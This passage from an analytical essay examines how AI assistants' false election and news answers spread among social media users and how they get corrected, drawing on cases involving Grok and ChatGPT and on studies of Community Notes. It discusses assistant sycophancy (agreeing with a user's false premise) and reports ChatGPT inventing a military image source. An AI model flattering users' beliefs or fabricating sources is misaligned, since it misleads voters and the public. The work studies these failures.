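The audit may understate personalisation, because an assistant can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The audit also used only questions that the researchers had written, whereas real users can request a slant. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a liberal Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, it supplied voter guides and described each race. The researchers say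 their preliminary numbers may change.

More importantly, the judges rated slant, which is different from falsehood. "Registration closes on October 5, a deadline that Democrats say is too early" is slanted if the rest of the answer leaves out the Republican view, but its date is correct. "Registration closes on October 19" is false and favours neither party. The audit gives no reason to think that ChatGPT would tell a Republican October 5 and a Democrat October 19.

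### Agreeing with what the user already believes

Personalisation would matter more for false claims if assistants were sycophantic, tending to agree with the user. A Republican might ask why Democratic officials are hiding the extra two weeks, and a sycophantic assistant would explain their motives. It would do the same for a Democrat who asked about Republican officials. This could produce a clean partisan split even if everyone used the same assistant and it had no political lean.

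But the users in this case already have the claim when they open the chat, possibly from Dana. Sycophancy would then strengthen a division that the follower network had created, and perhaps give people a better argument to post, but it could not create the division by itself.

Tests of how chatbots handle false political claims come close to measuring this. Chatbots debunked most of the propaganda stories in the NPR and NewsGuard test, even though half of the questions assumed the story was true. ISD gave assistants from six developers five prompts per state about past controversies or disputed claims, partly to see how the assistants handled unverified claims that users raised.

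Both tests can show whether an assistant goes along with a false premise, but neither was designed to compare its answers to Republicans and Democrats. Researchers could make that comparison by sending ISD's disputed claims through the Princeton participants' accounts, with memory on and off, and checking whether the assistant rejected a false claim less often when it suited the user's party.

There is some evidence against strong sycophancy on matters of opinion. Hvylya reports on a *Financial Times* simulation in which chatbots discussed 61 political topics with simulated users. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Even when the bots had information about a user's politics, conversations on average pulled hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs. Simple flattery would have the opposite effect, but simulated users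 may not react as people would, and moderate opinions can still rest on false claims.

### What it would take to match the 2012 split

In the map of the 2012 rumours, at most about 2% of the tie weight ran between the anti-Obama and anti-Romney camps. To see how one-sided an assistant's false claims would have to be to match that, suppose each user picks up two of them, and each independently has a probability m of hurting the party that the assistant's answers tend to hurt. The two claims then hurt different parties with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 2% when m is about 99%.

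The next table is based on the generous assumption that false claims would be as one-sided as the slant or the forced choices in the tests above. For personalisation, it uses the share of answers that would fall on the user's side if they started evenly divided and then shifted by 0.10 standard deviations.

| Case | Claims on the favoured side (m) | Pairs that cross party lines |
|---|---|---|
| No slant | 50% | 50% |
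| ChatGPT with memory | 54% | 49.7% |
| Grok 4.7, forced choices | 92% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, forced choices | 97% | 5% |
| Needed to match 2012 | 99% | 2% |

With personalisation of the size found at Princeton, the map would look almost random. It could look much more like the 2012 pattern if each person used only one assistant and the assistants leaned strongly in opposite directions.

The camps on such a map would be Grok users and GPT users, however, and each could contain many supporters of both parties. Shin and colleagues inferred people's politics from the rumours they spread, so applying the same method to AI users might mislabel the users of two products as two partisan camps. The camps would match the parties only if Republicans and Democrats also tended to use different products.

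Lean combined with sorting is therefore the best candidate for reproducing the 2012 split without ties between users, but the evidence for it is weak. Renault and colleagues found sorting among people who ask bots for fact-checks on X, but the surveys show little of it elsewhere. Convovo found a strong lean in recommendations that the consumer apps normally refuse to give. Nobody has shown that the assistants' false claims lean the same way as those recommendations, or that each party's supporters mostly get the false claims that suit them.

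A partisan split among assistant users seems more likely to come from their own choices. Republicans and Democrats can ask about different scandals, ignore answers that embarrass their own side, and post answers that embarrass the other.

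## How an assistant's answer reaches people who did not ask

An assistant's answer can reach people who didn't ask for it when a user posts a screenshot or tags the assistant in a public thread. The rumour model applies again once a person has to decide whether to pass the answer on. Those decisions can make the posted answers much less accurate than the assistant's answers overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether Democratic officials are hiding an extension of the registration deadline, and the assistant wrongly confirms it to 100 of them. If 20 of those 100 post the exciting false answer, and only nine of the other 900 post the dull correct one, then 20 of the 29 posted answers (69%) are false, even though the assistant was right 90% of the time.

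### Grok's replies in public threads

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs studied the public route. They took a random sample of Grok's replies on X from March 7, 2025, when X introduced the feature, to May 28, and matched each reply with the request that prompted it, which gave them 169,137 pairs. Of the requests, 79.8% were replies in existing threads, and politics was the most common topic, at 38%. People mostly wanted information (36.6%) or to check a claim (17.8%), but 12.5% were arguing or looking for support in an argument.

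Few people saw Grok's answers. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The posts that people asked about averaged roughly 1.2 million views, although a few very popular ones probably raise that average. Bobek and colleagues think most readers never read far enough down a thread to see Grok's reply. People also asked late, a median of 5.2 hours after the thread began, though Grok then answered in less than three minutes.

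A median can't show how much the rare successes matter. If 999 replies get 44 views each and one gets a million, that one reply accounts for 96% of the views.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it heavily. I doubt the figure can support that conclusion, because it counts only the requests in their sample. According to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok produced about 450,000 posts in four days that June, so the sample, which covers nearly three months, probably contains only a small share of Grok's replies. If it contained 5% of them, and every user had asked exactly ten times, 79% of the users in the sample would still appear only once.

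*Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of X users a day were still asking Grok for fact-checks in March 2026.

### The photographs of sleeping troops

On June 9, 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them during protests against immigration raids. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them on X and blamed Trump for the conditions.

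One of the earliest replies asked why the pictures were so grainy. Tuquero's *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (2025) reports that the user attached a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT. The answer placed the troops at Kabul airport during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, dated the photograph August 19, 2021, and named a US military image library as the source. These details made the answer look well researched, but they also made it easy to check. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of that library for images of the evacuation published on that date. The search found 78 images, and neither photograph was among them.

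Other users then made the claim partisan. ChatGPT had given a place and a date, and one user turned these into an accusation that Newsom was "posting pictures of Biden's failed retreat from Afghanistan" to attack Trump. Another made a video in reply to a Democratic influencer who had shared the same photographs. Dana made the wrong deadline partisan in the same way.

Grok made the same mistake when people tagged it under posts with the photographs, so anyone who asked it for a second opinion could have got false confirmation. But its answers varied, and the Daily Dot quotes one in which Grok told a user that the images were real and credited the Chronicle. ChatGPT may also have misled more than one person, in which case the rumour had several starting points. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, recalls in a Michigan Public report (2025) that ChatGPT told users who submitted the image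 that it was fake.

The user who posted the screenshot later ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's article and wrote that the photographs were clearly not from Afghanistan. Fact-checkers published their findings the next day, and the Pentagon confirmed that the pictures were genuine. None of these reports measures how quickly the claim faded or how many of the people who repeated it saw a correction. The Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation* quotes the Chronicle's editor, who complained that hundreds of people, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, had falsely discredited the pictures.

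A rival rumour allows a rough comparison. Laura Loomer, a Trump ally with 1.7 million followers on X, posted that Newsom had used an AI-generated photo and that Democrats love lying. Dirks, of NewsGuard, gives two-day figures for both this post and the ChatGPT post that apparently started the Afghanistan claim:

| | Views | Likes | Likes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post quoting ChatGPT | 214,300 | 170 | 0.8 |
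| Loomer's post | 341,000 | 9,500 | 27.9 |

The ChatGPT post got a large audience but very little approval. Loomer gave an insult to followers who mostly agreed with her and could enjoy it, while many people who saw the ChatGPT post had probably come from Newsom's thread. We can't separate the effect of the audience from that of the wording with only two posts, and likes don't measure how often people reposted them. Still, the gap is what we would expect if partisans take up an assistant's answer only after a partisan has reworded it.

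### Grok and the ballot deadlines of 2024

In an earlier case, an answer from Grok moved from one platform to another. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on July 21, 2024, people were sharing the answer, according to which the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas.

Other people soon made use of Grok's answer. *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (Payne, 2024) describes an Instagram post from the same day that copied the list, with Grok's name on it, under a title mocking the Democrats. The poster went further than Grok's answer, claiming that nobody could take Biden's name off the ballot or put another one on, and that this would cost the party more than 130 electoral votes.

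Both the answer and the conclusion were false. Jindal and Sherman (2024) checked with the states for *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed* and found deadlines between August 20 and September 10. Biden wasn't on any ballot yet, because the party had not formally nominated him.

Outdated training data doesn't fully explain the mistake. Ohio and Alabama had moved their deadlines that year, but even the old ones, August 7 and August 15, had not yet passed. Grok also doesn't seem to have simply copied an existing rumour. PolitiFact found posts from as early as July 8 claiming that the Democrats had missed deadlines in Wisconsin, Georgia or Nevada, and none of those states was on Grok's list. Those posts may still have created an audience ready to believe the list.

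Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time. But in a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), the chief election officials of five of the nine states told Elon Musk that copies of the answer had reached millions of people. They didn't explain how they got that number. If it is right, most of those people had probably never used Grok.

Grok kept giving the false answer until July 31. Fernando (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* that, after the letter, X added a line directing users to Vote.gov above Grok's answers about elections. Neither change could affect the copies on other platforms. Meta's fact-checking programme flagged the post on Instagram.

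### One fake video and 312 answers

In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, DFRLab collected about 130,000 posts by Grok about the conflict. Nearly half dealt with misinformation or with whether something was true.

An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and tagged Grok to prove it, but Grok's reply contradicted him. Users went on to tag Grok 353 times about the video, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies wrongly said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, and some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

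Readers of a public thread can notice when an assistant gives inconsistent answers, which users in private chats would miss unless they compared their answers. If the answers varied at random, two replies would disagree 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) about whether the video showed the Tel Aviv airport.

An inconsistent assistant also gives partisans a choice of answers, even if it is usually right. If each request has a 31% chance of a false confirmation, someone who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.69³), and can post that one and leave out the others.

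Most people who saw the video probably never saw any of Grok's replies. If each of the 312 replies had 44 views, the median in Bobek and colleagues' sample, together they would have had about 14,000, or 0.2% of the video's views. Replies under such a popular post may well have had more views, but even ten times as many would be only 2% of the video's.

Grok was more consistent on another rumour, that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent. In all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok said it could not verify the claim.

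### How often people pass answers on, and under whose name

The median of zero reposts means that at least half of Grok's public replies were never reposted. It doesn't count screenshots or people who repeat an answer in their own words, which is how both the photograph claim and the ballot claim spread. Reporters wrote about those two cases because they had spread, so the cases can't be used to estimate a rate either. The figure of 0.2 people per user in the earlier seeding example therefore remains an assumption.

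People who repeat an answer have a reason not to mention where they got it. Bobek and colleagues cite evidence that people think less of others for using AI, and suggest this may discourage repeated use of Grok in public. In the photograph case, posts that Tuquero quotes stated the 2021 date as fact and didn't mention ChatGPT. The narrator of the video pointed to a screenshot saying that the picture appeared in "official U.S. military releases". ChatGPT had invented this source, which now made the claim look official. A label on AI content can't affect followers if it is lost at the first repost.

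The effect of keeping the label is less clear. Bobek and colleagues cite an experiment by Chae and Tewksbury in which fact-checks were no less persuasive when people thought AI was involved. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, reactions split by party once participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, which suggests that the assistant's name can matter more than the fact that it is an AI. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, thinks people tend to trust technology, especially when it tells them something they want to believe (The Hill, *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles*).

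If Linvill is right, an assistant's name would make a claim more convincing mainly in the party that already likes it. That would widen the gap between the two parties' growth factors and so make homophily matter more. But the two experiments tested fact-checks, which usually correct a claim. A friend's post that cites Grok to support a false claim may work differently. A direct test would be to show people the same false post with and without the assistant's name and record whether they would share it.

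### Errors that come back as answers

Many assistants search the web before they answer, and Grok also draws on posts on X. If users post an assistant's wrong answer, the assistant can later find those posts and repeat the answer to somebody new.

Suppose such a loop affects an assistant that would get 5% of its answers on some subject wrong anyway, and each day's posts about its errors add 0.4 times that day's error rate to the next day's. The error rate then goes from 5% to 7%, 7.8% and 8.1%, and levels off at 5 / (1 − 0.4) = 8.3%. This is the same formula as for the reach of a seeded claim, with the strength of the loop, here 0.4, in place of R. With a strength of 1 or more, the error rate would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it or nearly every answer was wrong.

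Material on X, including corrections, can get into Grok's answers very quickly. The earliest screenshot showing the Community Note on the airport video dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok was citing the note by 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few of its replies still called the video real.

An assistant's answer can also spread falsehoods to people who did not ask. For much of a week in October 2025, Grok's replies to users wrongly dated a new aerial video on the news channel MSNBC to 2017. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, Grok cited a Community Note that was only a proposal and had not passed any check. Its replies in effect published the note without raters' approval. Several prominent politicians then accused MSNBC of lying, including Senator Ted Cruz, who later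 deleted his post.

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ relays a similar finding from the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat in March 2026, when other misinformation on X appeared to shape Grok's answers. RTÉ also describes the opposite failure, in which a correction did not change Grok's answer. Grok identified a video of fires in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles, and kept doing so after Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise its answer to match a Community Note.

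The MSNBC error seems to have started with a person, so it shows how a user's claim can gain authority by passing through an assistant before it reaches partisans. It doesn't show an assistant's own mistake coming back in later answers. The troop photographs might show this, because Grok repeated ChatGPT's error on the day users were posting it on X. But Grok may have made the mistake independently, and the published accounts don't establish which came first. The closest match is the mistake ChatGPT copied from a Georgia voting site that had a lot of AI-generated content.

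So each part of the loop does happen, but we can't judge from these cases how strong the loop is. To measure this, a developer could take questions its assistant had recently got wrong and ask each one twice, once with normal search and once with every page that quotes the earlier answer removed. The difference in error rates would be the loop's contribution.

### Simulating rumours with AI agents

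Outsiders can't run that test or see private chats, but they can simulate the whole process with language models playing the users. Each simulated user, or agent, gets a description of a person, a set of contacts and a feed of posts, and the model decides what that person would repost. In a simulation, unlike on X, a researcher can release the same rumour many times, with more or less homophily, or with and without an assistant that searches the agents' posts.

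The agents can react to the wording of a post, whereas the people in the mathematical models take up a claim at a fixed rate. A simulation could therefore compare the bare date of October 19 with Dana's version. However, the agents' reactions come from a language model and may differ from human reactions in ways that affect the result.

The agents in a simulation may be too much alike. In the earlier example with ten heavy sharers among 1,000 believers, R was 0.8 and a claim that started with one random believer had a 99% chance of going no further. If every simulated agent instead passed the claim to an average of 0.8 others, with only chance variation, R would be the same but the claim would stop at the first person just 45% of the time. The simulation would therefore be badly wrong about how rumours start, even with the correct average.

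Old rumours are also a poor test. A model trained on fact-checks of the Klan slogan rumour can already identify it as false, so an agent's refusal to share it is weak evidence of what a voter would have done in 2012.

Simulations of the return loop have a further problem if the same model plays both the assistant and the users. Whatever led the assistant to its mistake could also make the mistake look plausible to the simulated users. They would then repeat it more readily than people would, making the loop seem stronger than it is. Using different models for the two roles would reduce this problem, but models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

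## How false claims are corrected among followers and at the source

Before a follower of Dana's stops believing the October 19 date, someone has to see the claim, object to it and be believed. If an assistant gives the wrong date, its developer can correct the answer for everyone who asks later without having to persuade anyone. But the developer has to learn of the mistake first, and the correction doesn't reach people who were already given the wrong date.

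### Corrections from friends and strangers

Twitter users who had posted a false rumour were more than twice as likely to accept a correction from a mutual follower (someone they followed who also followed them) as from someone with no Twitter tie to them. Drew Margolin, who led the study, says in a Cornell University press release that people don't want to look foolish in front of friends but care less what strangers think. Users accepted corrections less often when the rumour was political, but even then they were more likely to accept one from someone they had a tie to. Margolin suggests that people can take a friend's warning as a sign that the rumour could hurt a shared cause, but a stranger's complaint as a sign that the rumour is working.

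Most corrections don't come from friends. *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (Hannak, Margolin and colleagues, 2014) examined about 1,500 replies from 2012 and 2013 that linked to a fact-checking site. Strangers wrote half of them and mutual followers wrote 29%. Users were over three times as likely to respond to mutual followers, but those exchanges took place almost entirely at the edges of a network that otherwise consisted of partisans sniping at one another. Homophily may partly explain why more corrections don't come from friends. Users' friends mostly share their politics, so they have the least reason to object, even though their objections are more likely to get a response.

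These studies observed corrections rather than assigning them, so friendship may not have made the difference, because people may correct only friends they expect to listen. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, ran an experiment in which bots posing as Democrats or Republicans sent corrections to 1,586 users who had shared false political articles. Some of the bots followed the user and liked three of the user's tweets the day before sending the correction.

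Among users of the bot's own party, this weak tie raised the share who reacted to the correction by 6.6 percentage points. Most of the increase (5.2 points) came from people who argued back. The share who accepted the correction, deleted the tweet or liked the reply rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Without the tie, sharing a party with the bot made almost no difference. Being followed by a bot is a much weaker connection than friendship, so the experiment doesn't refute the Cornell result, but it suggests that a platform can't produce the effect by connecting people.

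### Why debunked rumours keep going

Correcting one person may do little to stop a rumour. In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 16,672 cascades of photos on Facebook, with about 62 million shares, in which somebody had posted a comment linking to the fact-checking site Snopes. Users who had reshared a false rumour were 4.4 times as likely to delete their copy if it received such a comment. When they left it up, resharing from that copy dipped only temporarily. Of all reshares from corrected copies of false rumours, 51.9% came after the first Snopes comment.

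Corrections also reached few copies of a false rumour. The researchers estimated that about one in 290 shares drew a Snopes comment. Even if every corrected user had deleted the post before anybody reshared it, a rumour's R of 1.2 would have fallen only to 1.196.

A correction has to spread through the same ties as the rumour, and people have little reason to pass on a plain one. In 2011, a rumour that Facebook would start charging for access produced 12.7 million posts. Serious messages debunking it reached about 5,000 copies. Three parodies, including one that told users to avoid the fee by dancing the Macarena naked on the dining room table, reached more than 8.6 million.

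### Homophily and the decision to check

People can also check a claim themselves when they first hear it. *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, by Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, models how homophily affects this checking. The population has two equal groups, one that initially leans towards the truth and one that leans towards the rumour. On hearing either claim, people decide how much effort to put into checking it. Those whose check succeeds learn the truth, and everyone else keeps their group's view. People then pass on whatever they believe.

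Let p again be the share of contacts within a person's own group. Let l be the chance that someone successfully checks a claim they lean towards, and h the chance for a claim they lean against. Solving the model's equations for the long run gives the share of believers among informed members of the group that leans towards the rumour:

s = (1 − h) / (1 − p(h − l)).

Nobody in the other group believes the rumour. If h is 0.5 and l is 0.2, then s is 59% with even mixing and 68% with p = 0.9. Homophily helps the rumour here because people hear more claims that suit them, and they check those claims less.

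Having mostly like-minded contacts also has an opposite effect, because it gives you more reason to check claims. If nine in ten of your contacts lean the same way as you, hearing your own side's claim from one of them is weak evidence for it, and hearing the other side's claim is more surprising. If this raised h to 0.6 and l to 0.3, s would fall to 55% even with p = 0.9. Merlino and colleagues show that either effect can be stronger, depending on how readily extra effort turns into successful checks.

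A one-off information campaign has no lasting effect in this model because the starting numbers don't appear in the formula. The campaign adds believers in the truth for a while, but as new people arrive, the same checking habits restore the old ratio. Merlino and colleagues therefore expect links to sources to work better than labels that only call a post disputed.

Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about correction. The first is that people never revise an opinion once they have formed it, so no one can talk a believer out of a rumour. The second is that a check never confirms a falsehood. If people checked the deadline with an assistant that also gave October 19, more checking would produce more believers.

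### Notes that work but come late

Everyone who sees a post also sees its Community Note, regardless of who Dana's friends are. To measure the effect of these notes, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* tracked 40,078 posts with a proposed note from March to June 2023. Raters approved a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had grown in the same way until the note was approved but never got a visible note themselves.

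In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would have, so people who saw the post were roughly 38% less likely to repost it. Over the post's whole life, though, the note prevented only 11.6% of reposts. The gap between 46.1% and 11.6% implies that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. The table divides the posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared.

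| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts with notes also had shorter repost chains and lower structural virality than similar posts that grew by the same amount, but they had no fewer direct reposts. Notes seem to influence the author's own followers less than people further from the author. The researchers suggest this may be because followers are more likely to share the author's beliefs (homophily) or because they are loyal to the author. A note under Dana's post would then have most of its effect after the claim had spread beyond Dana's followers.

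Notes on right-leaning posts reduced later reposts by 55.1%, compared with 41.8% for left-leaning posts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful.

Most false posts never display a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that in 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note reached "helpful" status. If notes appeared on the other 9% and prevented 11.6% of those posts' reposts, they would prevent only about 1% of reposts across all these posts, or somewhat more if the posts with notes were reposted more than the rest. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

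Users usually object to a misleading post during the delay before its first Community Note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the misleading posts in its sample had a fact-checking reply before the first note existed. By the time a typical first note was written, the median post already had about 15 such replies. But few readers see a reply far down a thread.

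Fact-checking notes don't seem to make the people they correct post less misleading content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much of it people posted after a correction, but the quarter of accounts with the most misleading records posted 8.3% more.

### Correcting an assistant

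An error is harder to notice in an assistant's answer than on X. Only the user sees a private answer, and they asked because they didn't know the date. The developer can test its product, search its records or wait for complaints, but no bystander will point out the error within minutes.

The false ballot deadlines that Grok gave in July 2024 were discovered because users had posted them in public. KING 5 reported that the correction still took more than a week. In the invented case, a correction that took ten days would have come too late for all 1,200 residents, because they asked within one week.

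The second step is to fix the problem. A developer can add an instruction, block a bad source, send users elsewhere or withdraw a feature, as Amazon did with Alexa's voter guides. Fortune (2024) reported that the five state officials who complained about Grok's ballot deadlines had asked X to direct election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the states' association of election officials. X instead added its line about Vote.gov, a federal site, a month after Biden's withdrawal. The line gave users somewhere to check Grok's answer below it, but didn't ensure that the answer was right.

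A fix can also fail, since a model is harder to edit than a web page. Grok kept giving the wrong location for the Tehran fires after X's head of product told it to change its answer. A fix that works can stop the false answer for everyone who asks later, whereas notes prevented less than half of later reposts.

Reaching the people who already have the wrong answer is the hardest step. According to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), X's change applied to people who asked Grok "going forward". In their reported responses to the 2026 tests, Amazon and Microsoft didn't mention contacting past users either. There seems to be no documented case of a developer telling users that a political answer it had given them was false.

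Unlike Dana, who can't know who read the post, a developer may have a record of who asked. But it would have to search private conversations for every one that gave the wrong date, which users may not welcome. This is hard because the wording varies and some users have deleted their chats or never logged in. The correction must then arrive in time, and someone who already has an answer has no reason to ask again.

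These losses multiply. The earlier estimate was that 43,000 people get the wrong date, October 19, from one assistant. If the developer finds 80% of the conversations, can contact 90% of those users, and 60% of them read the message before October 5, the correction reaches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43%, of the 43,000, which is about 18,600 people. The other 24,400 still have the wrong date, and so does anyone who heard it from a user, because those people aren't in the developer's records.

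### AI-written notes

AI can also speed up correction among followers. Since 2025, X has let people run AI accounts that propose Community Notes, which human raters judge like any others. Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) built one and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about posts that users had flagged, and an OpenAI model decided whether to write a note. The system skipped 29% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

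On a 0-to-100 helpfulness scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. Raters praised the AI notes' sources more often and called the notes biased less often. However, they also marked the AI notes as unnecessary more often, in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Helpfulness ratings don't directly measure accuracy.

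Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts and found that 13% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes. X didn't offer a post to the AI until enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports higher visibility for AI notes (18.0% of 31,464, compared with 8.9% of human notes), but it counted all human notes, including those on posts that hardly anyone had flagged. Both kinds of note took about six hours to get a verdict because both depend on human raters.

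In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator.

Mistakes by AI note writers can spread even when raters don't approve the notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) traces the false claim that MSNBC's video dated from 2017, which had seemed to start with a person, to a note proposed by an AI bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle. Senator Cruz based his post on screenshots of the unapproved note. The bot later acknowledged the error in public, with a screenshot of its wrong note. No developer is known to have done as much for users of a private assistant, though people who had seen only the first screenshot may well have missed the acknowledgement.

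### Chatbots as fact-checkers

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested private correction in two experiments with a total of 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One bot searched left-leaning news sites and expressed a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same for the right. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second each participant chose one. The table gives the average change in trust for the first experiment, then the second.

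| Bot's verdict | True headline | False headline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |

Correct verdicts worked across party lines, although trust in true but unwelcome headlines rose less when the bot also seemed politically distant from the reader. But when people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

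When the bot wrongly called a true headline false, the harm was about as large as the benefit of a correct verdict. The bot therefore helps on average if it is right about true headlines more than half the time, and the bots tested were right about 80 to 91% of them. But they had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so a general assistant might do worse. The experiments also measured trust only immediately afterwards, and only among people who had to use the bot.

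An AI label on a post may be less effective than a conversation. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, presented Republicans with invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Taken together, fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Neither experiment used a bot with a famous owner, such as Grok, and reactions to Grok's fact-checks did split by party.

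### What central control can break

A developer can introduce an error for every user through the same control it uses to correct one. The two bots in the headline experiments ran on the same OpenAI model and differed only in their instructions and the list of news sites they could search, yet the right-leaning bot recognised fewer of the true headlines (80 to 86%, compared with 88 to 91% for the other bot). Users of an ordinary assistant can't usually see such settings. A developer could alter them to favour a candidate, or remove a reliable source by mistake while trying to fix something else.

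If 1,000 people each check a deadline with a different friend, and each friend has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get a wrong date, and some of them will hear the right one from somebody else. If they all rely on one assistant whose latest update has a 10% chance of making its answer wrong, the expected number is also 100. But there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are, with few people around them who know the right date.

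If the company doesn't catch an error, people outside it have to, and they can do that only if they have other sources. Some already rely on the same AI models. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of human-written Community Notes cited Grok. If Grok had the deadline wrong, a note citing it could put the wrong date under a post that had the right one.

Community Notes requires agreement from raters who usually disagree before it shows a correction, but a developer can change an answer without anyone else's agreement. The developer could publish a dated list of the political answers it has corrected. Outsiders could then check the changes, and a voter who had been told October 19 could learn that the date was wrong, though the list would mostly help people who already had some reason to look.
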